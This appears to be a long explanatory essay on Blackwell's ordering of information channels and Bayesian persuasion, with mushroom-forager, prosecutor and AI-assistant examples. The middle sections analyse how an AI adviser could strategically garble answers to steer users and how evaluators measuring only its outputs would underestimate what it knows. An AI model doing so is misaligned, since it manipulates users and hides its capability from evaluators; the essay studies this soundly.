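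No channel can make this forager eat more than 83% of the time. The forager eats only when its posterior is at least 0.6, and its posteriors must average to the prior of 0.5. If it eats with probability q, then 0.6q is at most 0.5, so q is at most 5/6. In general, when the prior is below the threshold, the limit is the prior divided by the threshold, and the posteriors that reach it are 0 and the threshold itself, as *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) notes for a single persuader. The example assumes the forager eats when indifferent, but aiming for a posterior of 0.61 removes the tie and still gets the forager to eat 82% of the time.

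When actions are a matter of degree, the effect of better information on the average action depends on how people respond to it. If someone eats a portion proportional to the probability that the food is edible, the average portion is the same with every channel. If the portion is proportional to the square of that probability, better information raises the average, and if it is proportional to the square root, better information lowers it. *Bayesian comparative statics* (Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno, 2022) gives conditions under which a more precise signal makes actions more spread out and raises their average, and others under which it lowers their average. Applying these results requires knowing something about the recipients' payoffs, but a ranking for strangers was supposed to work without that knowledge.

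### The prosecutor and the judge

The forager example adapts one from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result in full. The judge never convicts without an investigation, and convicts 30% of the time after a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time.

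The judge knows how the investigation works and isn't fooled. Half of the people convicted are innocent, but every acquittal is correct, so the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gains because incriminating evidence is just strong enough to change the verdict, while exonerating evidence loses no convictions, since the judge would have acquitted anyway.

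Kamenica and Gentzkow reduce the search for the best investigation to a choice among distributions of posteriors. An investigation can produce any distribution whose average is the prior, so we can plot the persuader's expected payoff at each posterior and draw the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. The height of that curve at the prior is the most the persuader can get. In the judge example, the curve is a straight line from 0 when the probability of guilt is 0% to 1 when it is 50%, so its height at the prior of 30% is 0.6.

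Holding back information can also be benign. Kamenica (2019) mentions in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that Google could reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy information about traffic, even if every driver is rational and understands how the information is produced.

### How far an adviser can steer

Unlike the prosecutor, who can choose any investigation, a real adviser can pass on only what it knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their model covers this case if we treat the most informative result the persuader could obtain as the state. Choosing what to report then means choosing how much to garble that result. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, explicitly caps the persuader's information at some channel and allows any garbling of it.

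Suppose an adviser learns about the state through a channel C. It commits to a garbling G of C, the recipient knows G, and the recipient takes the best action a(y) after each answer y, settling ties in the adviser's favour. If w(a, s) is the adviser's payoff, we can define its *steering power* as

$$S(C)=\max_{G}\;\sum_{s}p(s)\sum_{y}G(y\mid s)\,w(a(y),s)$$

where the maximum is over all garblings G of C. The following corollary can be derived from Blackwell's theorem in a few lines: C gives at least as much steering power as another channel D, for every recipient and every aim the adviser might have, exactly when C dominates D.

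If C dominates D, then D is a garbling of C. Any plan open to an adviser who knows D is a garbling of D, and so also of C. An adviser who knows C can therefore copy that plan, and the recipient will respond in the same way. Conversely, suppose C always gives an adviser at least as much steering power as D. This includes advisers who have the same payoffs as the recipient. They can do no better than pass on everything, so their steering power equals the channel's value to the recipient. C is therefore at least as valuable as D for every recipient, so it dominates D.

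Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, prove a theorem of the same form about whether a persuader gains by learning something privately before choosing an experiment. The persuader cannot gain under any payoffs for the two sides if and only if the available experiments can already reproduce the private information together with any choice of experiment based on it. They also use a persuader who shares the recipient's preferences to illustrate how extra information can help.

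With two states, the converse holds even without an adviser who shares the recipient's goals, who someone worried about manipulation may say isn't steering anyone. It is enough to consider advisers who want the recipient to act as often as possible, whatever the state. The table shows how often these advisers can get a forager with an even prior to eat.

| What the adviser knows | Threshold 0.6, passing on everything | Threshold 0.6, best plan | Threshold 5/6, best plan |
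|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 65% channel | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| 80% assistant's answers | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Cautious assistant's answers | 25% | 62.5% | 33% |
| The state itself | 50% | 83% | 60% |

For example, an adviser who sees the 80% assistant's answers should recommend eating after every "edible" answer and half of the "poisonous" ones. The forager then eats 90% of the edible mushrooms and 60% of the poisonous ones. That is two poisonous mushrooms for every three edible ones, the worst ratio that a forager with a threshold of 0.6 will accept.

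In the earlier drawing, with edible mushrooms eaten on one axis and poisonous ones on the other, each threshold above the prior corresponds to a line from the origin. The adviser goes as far out along that line as the channel's parallelogram allows. If one channel's parallelogram extends at least as far as another's along every such line, its lower edge is nowhere above the other's, which we already know means that the channel dominates. The 80% assistant and the cautious assistant are incomparable, so neither gives more power over every forager. The 80% assistant gives more when the forager's threshold is 0.6, and the cautious one gives more when it is 5/6.

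The zeros in the last column illustrate a result in *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026). When tests are equally accurate in both states, a persuader whose best test falls below some minimum accuracy can't win approval. For a forager with an even prior, this minimum equals the threshold.

### A ceiling on influence

Steering power measures the most an adviser could do with its information, not the effect of a given set of answers. If an adviser knows the state and reports it, the forager with a threshold of 0.6 eats half the time, which is no more often than if the adviser passes on the answers of the 65% channel.

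If an AI system garbles what it knows, an evaluator who estimates its table from its answers will measure the garbled channel. An adviser who knows everything but follows the plan that gets the forager to eat 83% of the time names the right state only two thirds of the time, so it would look less accurate than the 80% assistant. A ceiling based on that table would be too low. To find the right ceiling, the evaluator would have to learn what the system knows as well as what it chooses to report.

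Limiting the adviser to short answers may not reduce its maximum influence either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader loses nothing by only recommending an action, so "yes" and "no" are enough when the recipient has two options. Limiting the number of possible answers can matter only if the recipient has more options than the adviser has answers. Aybas and Turkel (2020) work out what a persuader can achieve with a fixed number of messages in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*.

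The adviser also has to know the recipient to reach the ceiling. Under the 83% plan, a forager with a threshold of 0.7 never eats. If half of the foragers have a threshold of 0.6 and half have 0.9, and all receive the same answers, the 83% plan gets people to eat only 42% of the time. The best plan aims at the higher threshold and gets everyone to eat 56% of the time. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a sender who doesn't know the probabilities of the states and has only data on past behaviour. It finds that knowing those probabilities exactly is sure to be valuable to the sender in problems with two actions and many states.

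Better information about the state still helps an adviser who is unsure about the recipients, because the adviser can carry out any plan that worse information would allow. But learning about its users increases an adviser's influence without changing the rank of its channel. An assistant that remembers past conversations could therefore become better at steering people without knowing any more about the state.

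### Does the recipient lose when the adviser knows more?

Giving the adviser more power to steer the recipient doesn't necessarily harm the recipient. The forager with a threshold of 0.6 gets an expected payoff of 0 from every "best plan" in the table, the same as with no answers. Ichihashi proves this more generally. If the recipient has two actions and the adviser prefers the same one in every state, capping the adviser's information never changes the recipient's payoff and can only make the adviser worse off.

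The cap can help when their interests partly agree. In an example adapted from Ichihashi, a shop's AI assistant advises a customer on a product that is equally likely to suit the customer, not to suit the customer, or to be faulty. The customer gains 1 by buying a product that suits and loses 1 by buying either of the others. The shop gains 1 from selling a product that isn't faulty and loses 1 from selling one that is. If the assistant has full information, the shop does best when the assistant recommends every product that isn't faulty. The customer is then indifferent and buys, for an average payoff of 0, while the shop's average payoff is 2/3.

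If the assistant can learn only whether the product suits the customer, recommending unsuitable products brings the shop nothing on average, because half of them are faulty. The assistant can therefore recommend only suitable products, and the shop and the customer each get 1/3. By contrast, Ichihashi finds that limiting the persuader's information can't help the recipient when there are only two states and the persuader has a unique best strategy, however many actions there are.

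Another way to protect recipients is to put a filter between them and the persuader. Kosenko (2020) studies a mediator that can only garble the persuader's messages and has its own preferences. The persuader never benefits from the mediator, but the recipient may benefit if the mediator wants to reveal more than the persuader does but not everything.

### When the adviser can't commit

The corollary assumes that the adviser fixes its rule before it knows what it will have to report. Suppose instead that an adviser who wants the forager to eat can choose its words after looking at the mushroom. It will use whichever words are most likely to get the forager to eat, whether or not the mushroom is edible, so the forager learns nothing from them and never eats. The adviser therefore has no influence, however much it knows.

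Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who can commit gains at least as much as in any other form of communication, so that gain is still an upper limit for a sender who cannot commit. Without commitment, though, better information need not mean greater influence. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) finds that the best experiment for an uncommitted sender can be more informative than the one a committed sender would choose, less informative, or incomparable with it. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), when there are many states, a sender almost always benefits from commitment unless talk alone already gets the sender everything it wants.

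Recipients fare better in some of these settings. *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver When the Sender Has Transparent Motives* (2023) shows that better information for the sender leaves the recipient at least as well off if the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. Lichtig and Weksler (2022), in *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games*, reach a similar conclusion for senders who can withhold evidence but not fake it.

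A deployed AI model may be closer to a committed adviser than most people are. While its weights and instructions stay the same, it answers everyone by the same rule, like a school applying a grading policy, one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment. But the developer can change the rule, and users usually can't inspect it. Under the garbled plan, a user who wrongly assumes every "edible" is correct will eat 83% of the time, even with a threshold of 0.99. Someone with the same threshold who knows the rule would eat at most about 51% of the time.

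The corollary also takes the adviser's channel as given, whereas an AI system with search tools can decide what to look up. Alonso and Câmara describe a prosecutor who can investigate a suspect's bank accounts in only one of two countries. The judge convicts only if certain of guilt. The suspect has an account in one of the countries, and the money in it is equally likely to be legal or corrupt. An uninformed prosecutor picks the right country half the time and wins a conviction 25% of the time. A tip about which country to investigate contains no evidence about guilt, but it raises the conviction rate to 50%. To compare two AI systems with search tools, we would have to consider everything each could find out and how it decides where to look.

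The model leaves out influence that doesn't work through information about the state. A warm tone or a confident manner has no effect on a recipient who follows Bayes' rule if it is equally common in every state, and neither does repeating an answer the recipient has already taken into account. Real people may respond to all of these. The model also leaves out trust built over many conversations, because the corollary covers one answer and one decision. Even with rational recipients, the results change when information arrives over time. Bizzotto and Vigier (2020), in *Can a Better Informed Listener be Easier to Persuade?*, find that more informative outside news can make a persuader better off when the persuader supplies information over several periods but can't commit in advance to what it will reveal later.

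## What must be true of the recipient for the ranking to hold?

Blackwell's theorem holds for every prior, set of actions and payoff, but it makes assumptions about the recipient that most real people don't meet. It assumes the recipient knows how often the channel gives each answer in each state, applies Bayes' rule without error or effort, has no other information correlated with the answer given the state, and acts alone. If any of these assumptions fails, the recipient can do worse with the higher-ranked channel.

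### Knowing the channel

Suppose an AI system gives the probability that a mushroom is edible as either 99% or 1%, each half the time, but the answer it favours is right only 80% of the time. It differs from the 80% assistant only in its wording. A recipient who knows the system's record reads "99%" as 80% and "1%" as 20%, so the exaggeration does them no harm.

A recipient who believes the figures can do worse than with no answer. For example, suppose a threshold recipient with an even prior and t = 0.9 gains 0.1 by eating an edible mushroom and loses 0.9 by eating a poisonous one. With no answer, they leave the mushroom alone and get 0. After "99%" they eat it, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. This happens half the time, so their average payoff is −0.05. They would be better off with silence, even though the channel dominates it. The 65% channel would also be better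 for them if its accuracy were correctly stated, because they would never eat after its answers.

The exaggeration harms only some users. Someone with a threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 eats after "99%" and not after "1%", whether they believe the figures or correct them. Someone with a threshold of 0.1 would eat without an answer, for an average payoff of 0.4. If they believe the figures, they stop eating after "1%", when one mushroom in five is still edible, and their average falls to 0.35. The quiz player with an even prior scores 0.8 whether they believe the figures or correct them, so a benchmark that counts correct answers doesn't reveal the problem.

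If the system were calibrated, most of this difficulty would disappear. The stated probability would be the correct posterior for anyone whose prior matches the base rates in the questions the system is calibrated on. Other people would still have to adjust it. Suppose the system is calibrated for a wood where half the mushrooms are edible. An answer of "80%" then means that the evidence favours edible by 4 to 1. In a wood where only one mushroom in five is edible, the prior odds are 1 to 4, so the correct posterior is 50%.

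### Channels known only in part

Most users know something about a system's error rates, but not the exact figures. Wang (2022), in *Informativeness orders over ambiguous experiments*, models this with a second unknown, such as the precision of a medical test, which matters to the recipient only because it affects the answers. Each level of precision gives an ordinary channel, and each belief about the precision gives an average of those channels. Wang proves that one partly known channel is at least as good as another for every recipient exactly when its average dominates the other's under every possible belief about the precision. The result holds for recipients who average over the possibilities, those who prepare for the worst, and those with almost any attitude in between, if they keep to the plan they made before seeing the answer.

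Comparing the channels separately at each level of precision isn't enough to rank them. Suppose an assistant's answers about whether a mushroom is edible are either always right or always wrong, and the user doesn't know which. In either case, the channel is perfect for someone who knows which case applies, so it dominates the 80% assistant. But a user who thinks the two cases are equally likely learns nothing from it.

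In Wang's main example, two hospitals use the same Covid test. At the first, the false positive and false negative rates could each be anywhere from 0 to 2%. The second has less experienced staff, and both of its rates are 1.01 times the first's. The first hospital's test dominates the second's, even though nobody knows how accurate either one is. A third test has false positive and false negative rates that are both known to be α. If α is 2% or more, the first hospital's test dominates the third. If α is 1%, the two are incomparable, because someone confident that the first hospital's error rates are below 1% prefers its test, while someone who fears they are near 2% prefers the third.

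Among recipients who judge each test by its worst case, the known test ranks higher whenever α is below 2%. These recipients agree on more pairs than recipients in general, so their ordering ranks more pairs. Lehrer and Shmaya's worst-case recipients ranked exactly the same pairs as everyone else, but those recipients knew the channel and were unsure only about the state.

*Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) uses two urns to show that someone who dislikes unknown odds may refuse even free information. A person guesses which urn a ball comes from, wins 1 for a correct guess, and can look at the ball's colour first. The first urn contains six green balls, three blue and one of unknown colour, and the second contains two green, five blue and three of unknown colour. Suppose the person dislikes unknown odds so much that they value a bet they know nothing about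 at 0.1. Guessing blind is worth 0.5 to them and guessing after seeing the colour is worth about 0.57, so in this case they look.

Now suppose there are ten more balls, and the person knows neither their colours nor which urn they are in. Guessing without seeing the drawn ball's colour is worth about 0.37, and guessing after seeing it about 0.33, so the person would rather not look. Before the draw, a third of their belief is not committed to either urn. Under Eichberger and Pasichnichenko's cautious updating rule, which allows for every possible colour of the unknown balls, that share grows to about 60% once the person sees the drawn ball's colour.

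Their paper also proves an equivalence like Blackwell's for people who don't mind being unsure how often each answer comes, however much they dislike being unsure about the states. The better source's partly known posteriors must average out to the worse source's, weighted by how often each answer occurs. If that frequency is partly unknown, the unknown share is split evenly among the answers it might belong to. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko also cite an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which most participants who disliked unknown odds placed a negative value on information.

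### Updating by Bayes' rule

A recipient can know a channel's error rates exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from an answer. Many people react too weakly to evidence, and even this cautious kind of error is enough to make the ranking fail.

The earlier forager has an even prior and a threshold of 0.6, gaining 2 from eating an edible mushroom and losing 3 from eating a poisonous one. A simple assistant answers "poisonous" a third of the time, always correctly, and otherwise answers "edible", which should raise the forager's probability that the mushroom is edible to 75%. A more detailed assistant splits the "edible" cases equally into "probably edible", at 62.5%, and "very probably edible", at 87.5%. It dominates the simple assistant, because merging its two favourable answers reproduces the simple assistant's answers.

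Suppose the forager moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. With the simple assistant, "edible" raises the forager's belief to 62.5%, so the forager eats, as they should, and averages 0.5. With the detailed assistant, "very probably edible" raises the belief to about 69%, and the forager eats, but "probably edible" raises it only to about 56%, and the forager leaves a mushroom that was worth eating. The average falls to 0.458. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives this example without the mushroom setting.

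Reacting too strongly to an answer is worse than reacting too weakly. Suppose an assistant's favourable answer should raise the probability of edible to 56%, but the forager raises it to 62.5% and eats. The favourable answer comes eight times in nine, so the forager's average payoff is about −0.17. Someone who underreacts misses opportunities but never does worse than with no answer, whereas someone who overreacts can lose any amount, depending on the decision problem. The person who believes the "99%" forecasts overreacts in the same way, treating a correct posterior of 80% as 99%.

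Whitmeyer asks which ways of updating preserve Blackwell's ranking. The main theorem covers rules under which a recipient whose correct posterior is p believes φ(p), where φ can be any function but must be the same for every channel. Whitmeyer calls a rule *strictly Blackwell monotone* if a better channel never lowers the recipient's true expected payoff in any decision problem and a strictly better channel raises it in at least one. Among the rules the theorem covers, only Bayes' rule is strictly Blackwell monotone.

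We can see why by looking at a threshold recipient with two states. This person acts when φ(p) reaches t, so their true expected payoff at the correct posterior p is

$$W(p)=\begin{cases}p-t & \text{if }\varphi(p)\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

W must be convex for more information never to hurt. If the recipient's belief reaches t when the correct posterior is some other number, W jumps at that posterior, but a convex function can jump only at the ends of its domain. The halfway forager's belief reaches 0.6 when the correct posterior is 0.7. Its expected payoff there jumps from 0 to 5 × 0.7 − 3 = 0.5, so a channel that spreads a posterior of 0.75 to either side of 0.7 can lower the expected payoff.

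With two states, a second kind of rule passes the weaker test that more information never hurts. A person might refuse ever to be more than 95% or less than 5% sure of anything, but otherwise apply Bayes' rule correctly. They act when they should if their threshold for acting is between these limits. If it is outside them, they do the same thing whatever the answer, so information neither helps nor hurts. Whitmeyer calls this *extreme-belief aversion* and proves that, with two states, it is the only kind of continuous distortion under which the ranking holds. It fails the strict test because a channel that separates cases at 96% from cases at 99% is better than one that merges them, but this person can't benefit from the difference.

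With three or more states (possible answers to the question), the only continuous updating rules for which more information never hurts are Bayes' rule and keeping one fixed belief whatever the AI says. Someone whose way of capping their confidence works with two states may therefore be hurt by a better channel when there are three.

The theorem's conclusion need not hold if the distortion depends on the whole channel. Whitmeyer constructs a strictly monotone rule in which the recipient caps their beliefs but raises the cap as the channel becomes more informative. With an even prior, the cap is about 55% for the 65% channel, 68% for the 80% assistant and 100% for a perfect one. But Bayes' rule is again the only strictly monotone rule if the recipient meets two conditions. They must keep their prior when an answer is uninformative, and they must form the same belief from an answer under any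 two channels that give it the same probability in each state.

### Reading and computing

The theorem also assumes that the recipient can work out everything an answer implies, however much computation that takes. Suppose an assistant encrypts its answer, "edible" or "poisonous", with a published key, after attaching 128 random bits so that the same word looks different each time. Because the key is public, a recipient with unlimited computing power could encrypt both words with every possible string of bits until one result matched the message. Blackwell's ordering therefore ranks the encrypted answer exactly as high as the plain one. But at a trillion attempts per second, the search could take 2 × 10¹⁹ years, and if there is no shortcut, a real person without the private key learns nothing.

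Part of the theorem still holds if we count only noise that the recipient can add in practice. The easy direction of the proof still works for anyone who can alter the first channel's answers themselves. Encrypting a word takes a fraction of a second, so a user with the plain answer can simulate the encrypted one. Recovering the plain answer from the encrypted one is impractical, so the plain answer now ranks strictly higher, as it should. The harder direction does not carry over so easily, because it assumes the recipient can choose any rule for turning answers into actions, and some of those rules may take too long to follow.

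Even when a report is not encrypted, a person may not read all of it. Suppose one assistant's report contains everything in another's, plus a decisive warning on page 40. The first report dominates the second, but for a user who reads only one page, the channels to compare are the first pages, and the ranking of the full reports does not determine how those pages rank. If the first report opens with background and the second with its conclusion, this user should choose the second.

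The effort of interpreting an answer can reverse a ranking even for someone who reads everything. In the earlier example, where the assistant gives the probability that the forager's find is edible as 95%, 70%, 30% or 5%, the exact figure and the cut-down answer ("above 90%" or "below 90%") were both worth 0.175 to the forager. If the exact figure takes even slightly more effort to interpret, the forager is better off with the cut-down answer.

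### What the recipient already knows

Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a fair coin determines a key that is also 0 or 1. A channel outputs the XOR of the two, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An evaluator who tabulates the probability of each answer in each state will find 50% in every entry, so the channel ranks at the bottom of Blackwell's ordering, tied with giving no answer. But someone who has the key can always work out the state from the answer.

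| Channel | Quiz player without the key | Quiz player with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% assistant | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| State combined with the key | 0.5 | 1 |

The key is also worthless on its own, since it is only a coin toss. *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) studies when one source makes another more valuable, and this is an extreme case. A milder version is common in conversation. "It's the same species as the one you found yesterday" gives a stranger no information about whether a mushroom is safe, but it may settle the question for the person who ate yesterday's.

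Blackwell's result about the field guide does not apply here because it requires the recipient's other information to be independent of the answer once we know the state. Let R(w | s) be the probability that the recipient's other source gives w in state s. If D is a garbling of C with noise matrix M, and w is independent of the answers given the state, the joint probability of hearing z from D and w from the other source is

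$$D(z\mid s)\,R(w\mid s)=\sum_{y}C(y\mid s)\,R(w\mid s)\,M(z\mid y)$$

The same noise matrix therefore turns C combined with the other source into D combined with that source, so the first combination still dominates the second. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* showed that such a source can even make incomparable channels comparable. The formula fails for the key in the XOR example because anyone who knows the state and the answer can work out the key, so we can't multiply the probabilities of the answer and the key.

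The ranking can also reverse without a secret key. Suppose the forager who loses 5 from a poisonous mushroom already uses an 80% assistant and can add a second. One candidate is a copy of the first, also right 80% of the time. The other is right only 65% of the time but makes its mistakes independently. The copy dominates the weaker assistant when we compare the two alone. But the copy adds nothing to what the forager already has, so the forager's value stays at 0, while adding the weaker assistant raises it to 0.085.

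Two experts whose mistakes are independent are always dominated by a pair with the same individual accuracy who disagree more often. Cheng and Börgers (2024) show this in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, where they fix how often each expert gives each answer in each state and vary only how the two experts' answers go together. They restrict most of the analysis to two states and two answers per expert. If two 80% assistants make independent mistakes, the pair is worth 0.22 to the forager. If their mistakes never coincide, they disagree 40% of the time instead of 32%, but they are always right when they agree, and the pair is worth 0.30, even though each assistant's own table is the same in both cases.

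### A ranking that survives any side information

To rank two sources for people who may have any other information, we need to know both the sources' tables and how their answers are related to each other. We can describe this relation by imagining a hidden random number, drawn along with the state, and treating each source as a rule that determines its answer from the state and the number. If two sources err for the same values of the number, they will make the same mistakes.

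In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) identify when one source is more valuable than another whatever the recipient wants and whatever other sources they have. Their condition, called *reveal-or-refine*, is that after every answer from the better source, the recipient knows either the state or what the worse source would have answered. Knowing the state is enough because a recipient who knows it has no use for any other information.

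The condition separates two operations that Blackwell's ordering treats alike. Shortening an answer by a fixed rule, such as replacing a probability with "above 50%" or "below 50%", always meets the condition, because anyone with the full answer can work out the shortened one. The full answer is therefore at least as good for everyone, whatever else they know. Adding random noise usually doesn't meet the condition. The 80% assistant dominates the 65% version that comes through a faulty connection, but nobody can tell from the original answer what the connection will deliver. A quiz player who knows on which mushrooms the delivered answer is wrong scores 1 with the faulty version, but only 0.8 with the original answers.

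Cheng and Börgers describe the condition as "significantly more demanding than Blackwell dominance". Two separately trained AI systems are unlikely to meet it unless one is nearly perfect. This is because any answer from the better system that leaves doubt about the state would have to determine exactly what the other system would say. An evaluator can be more confident that the condition holds between a system's output and a shortened version of that output.

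### Answers that arrive over time

The theorem also assumes that the whole answer arrives at once, before the recipient makes a single decision. Suppose instead that the recipient can ask two assistants in turn, one right 75% of the time and the other right two thirds of the time, with independent mistakes. The more accurate assistant dominates the other, but *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) adapts an example from Greenshtein in which it is better to ask the less accurate one first.

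Suppose a forager is 80% sure that a mushroom is edible, gains 1 from eating an edible one and loses 10 from eating a poisonous one. After the first assistant answers, the forager can decide at once or give up 0.1 to wait for the second. The best policy is to eat only if both assistants say "edible", so the forager leaves the mushroom as soon as the first one says "poisonous". The final choice is therefore the same in either order, and the order affects only how often the forager waits. The 75% accurate assistant says "edible" 65% of the time and the less accurate one does so 60% of the time, so asking the less accurate one first leaves the forager 0.005 better off on average.

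Comparing whole sequences of answers in this setting requires a more complicated version of garbling, which we can't check one period at a time. The comparison is simpler if the ranking must also hold whatever else the recipient knows. Whitmeyer and Williams prove that one sequence is then at least as good as another exactly when it meets the reveal-or-refine condition in every period, counting everything the recipient has heard so far.

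The proof is short. If the condition holds, the recipient of the better sequence can copy the choices of the other sequence's recipient until they learn the state, after which no further information could help them. If the condition fails in some period, we can choose a decision problem in which only that period's action matters, and the result of Brooks and colleagues guarantees that someone prefers the other sequence. Neither order of the forager's two assistants is better for everyone by this standard, because the 75% assistant's answers neither settle the state nor determine what the other assistant will say.

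### Recipients who affect one another

Someone acting alone can always ignore an answer, but a player in a game can't stop the others from using it. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives the example of two banks that must each borrow today or tomorrow. One day is good for borrowing and the other is bad. If both banks borrow on the good day, each makes $10 million. If only one does, it makes $25 million and the other loses $1 million. If both borrow on the bad day, each loses $5 million.

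Suppose the first bank knows which day is good and the second has no idea. In one equilibrium, the first bank picks the good day and the second chooses at random. The first expects $17.5 million and the second $4.5 million. If a public source announces the good day, both pick it and make $10 million each. The announcement costs the first bank $7.5 million and lowers their combined profits from $22 million to $20 million.

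Lagziel and colleagues call such a public source an *oracle*. Unlike the committed adviser of the previous section, an oracle has no aims of its own. It knows which of several groups of states contains the true one and chooses a rule for what to announce. The ranking holds the players' private information fixed. One oracle dominates another if, in every game and for every rule the second could use, the first has a rule that leads to the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

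If announcements can't involve chance, one oracle dominates another exactly when it can always leave every player with the same information as the other would, given what each player already knows. The dominating oracle may know less than the other. For example, suppose there are four states and a player already knows whether the true state is one of the first two or the last two. An oracle that can identify only the fourth state can then do everything for this player that one able to identify both the third and the fourth can do, because a player who hears "not the fourth" can work out whether the state is the third.

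Allowing random announcements makes dominance harder to achieve. Suppose that in states 1 and 2, only Ann is unsure which one is true, while in states 3 and 4, only Bob is. One oracle can't distinguish state 1 from 4 or state 2 from 3. Another can't distinguish 1 from 3 or 2 from 4. If announcements can't be random, each oracle can either reveal the true state to whoever is unsure or reveal nothing useful, so the two are equivalent.

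By randomizing, either oracle can make an announcement that is one and a half times as likely in state 2 as in state 1, so Ann leans towards state 2. But the first oracle's announcement also makes Bob lean towards state 3, while the second's makes him lean towards state 4. Neither oracle can reproduce the other's combination of beliefs, so neither dominates. Lagziel and colleagues call this kind of connection an *information loop*. Without loops, one oracle dominates another exactly when it can distinguish every pair of states that the other can, within each group of states that the players jointly know to contain the true one. They leave the full condition open for cases with loops and more than two such groups.

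### Learning from what other people do

One person's information can also affect others when no one's payoff depends on what anyone else does. Online shoppers, for example, see how many people have bought a product as well as its description. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, study a line of people who all face the same decision problem. Each person gets a private answer from the same channel and sees what everyone before them did, but not the answers those people received. One channel is *more socially valuable* than another if everyone in the line does at least as well with it, whatever the decision problem and whichever equilibrium they reach.

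One channel can dominate another and still fail this test. Suppose a mushroom is equally likely to be edible or poisonous, and everyone gains 1 from eating an edible one and loses 3 from a poisonous one, so eating is worthwhile only if they are at least 75% sure it is edible. The better assistant identifies 80% of edible mushrooms and 90% of poisonous ones with certainty, and otherwise says "unsure". The noisier assistant replaces a quarter of the "edible" answers with "unsure", so it identifies only 60% of the edible mushrooms. The expected payoffs below use numbers chosen to fit an example from Sato and Shimizu.

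| Place in the line | Better assistant | Noisier assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4000 | 0.3500 |
| Second | 0.4800 | 0.4850 |
| Third | 0.4960 | 0.4985 |

The first person does better with the better assistant, as Blackwell's theorem requires, but everyone after them does worse. With the better assistant, "unsure" means the mushroom has only a two-thirds chance of being edible, so an unsure person leaves it. The next person can't tell whether the first was unsure or knew it was poisonous. With the noisier assistant, "unsure" means an 80% chance that it is edible, so an unsure person eats it. Anyone who leaves the mushroom must know it is poisonous, and everyone behind them can tell. If people could see earlier answers instead of earlier actions, the better assistant would never be worse for anyone.

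Sato and Shimizu prove that one channel is more socially valuable than another exactly when everyone does at least as well with it as with the other, even if users of the other channel could see all the earlier answers. Few channels meet this standard. Unless the rival is uninformative, a channel with finitely many answers must sometimes establish with certainty that a mushroom is edible and sometimes that it is poisonous. The 80% assistant never provides certainty, so it isn't more socially valuable than its own 65% garbling. With the 80% assistant, two people in a row may hear "edible" and eat a poisonous kind of mushroom. A third who hears "poisonous" still has reason to think it edible, and everyone after that may copy the mistake.

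The strictness comes partly from the definition, which compares the least favourable equilibrium under one channel to the most favourable equilibrium under the other. Sato and Shimizu also consider a looser version that requires an improvement in only some equilibrium, but it is still stricter than Blackwell's ordering.

They offer a simpler condition that is sufficient when there are two states. One channel is more socially valuable than another if, in Blackwell's ordering, an assistant that sometimes reveals the state and otherwise says nothing useful ranks between them. People with this intermediate assistant can do as well by watching others' actions as by seeing others' answers, because anyone who learns the state acts on it and anyone who doesn't copies the person before them. An assistant is therefore more socially valuable than the 65% channel if it reveals the answer at least 30%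 of the time in each state, whatever it says otherwise. For the 80% assistant, the corresponding threshold is 60%.

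## Can a looser ordering or a single number rank the remaining pairs?

Several orderings rank more pairs of channels than Blackwell's does, but some of them leave out certain recipients. Others allow the higher-ranked channel to be worse for a recipient by a limited amount, and others apply only when the recipient sees many answers instead of one.

The fault checkers C and D are a good test for these proposals. Half of all parts are faulty. C flags every faulty part and half of the sound ones, while D flags half of the faulty parts and none of the sound ones. The brake maker, with a threshold of 0.2, does better with C, and someone with a threshold of 0.8 does better with D. None of the proposals below ranks one checker above the other, though several rank them as equal.

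### States with a natural order

Suppose a part can be sound, slightly faulty or badly faulty, and its owner can run it at full load, run it lightly or scrap it. A decision problem like this is *monotone* if evidence for a higher state never makes it better to switch to a lower action. The statistician Erich Lehmann introduced an ordering for such problems in 1988.

Lehmann's ordering also arranges the answers from low to high. It compares channels F and G by matching their answers in each state. An answer y from G is matched with the answer x from F at the same percentile, so that in that state F gives x or lower exactly as often as G gives y or lower. F is *more accurate* than G if, for every y, the matching x never falls as the state rises.

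Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, restates this condition in terms of noise. Unlike Blackwell, Kim lets the noise depend on the state, but only in a misleading direction. For any given original answer, the noise must lean towards lower answers when the state is higher. Kim calls the result a *monotone quasi-garbling*.

In an example adapted from Kim, half of the parts are slightly faulty, a quarter are sound and a quarter are badly faulty. Two checkers each answer "high" or "low", with these probabilities of "high":

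| | Sound | Slightly faulty | Badly faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second checker | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

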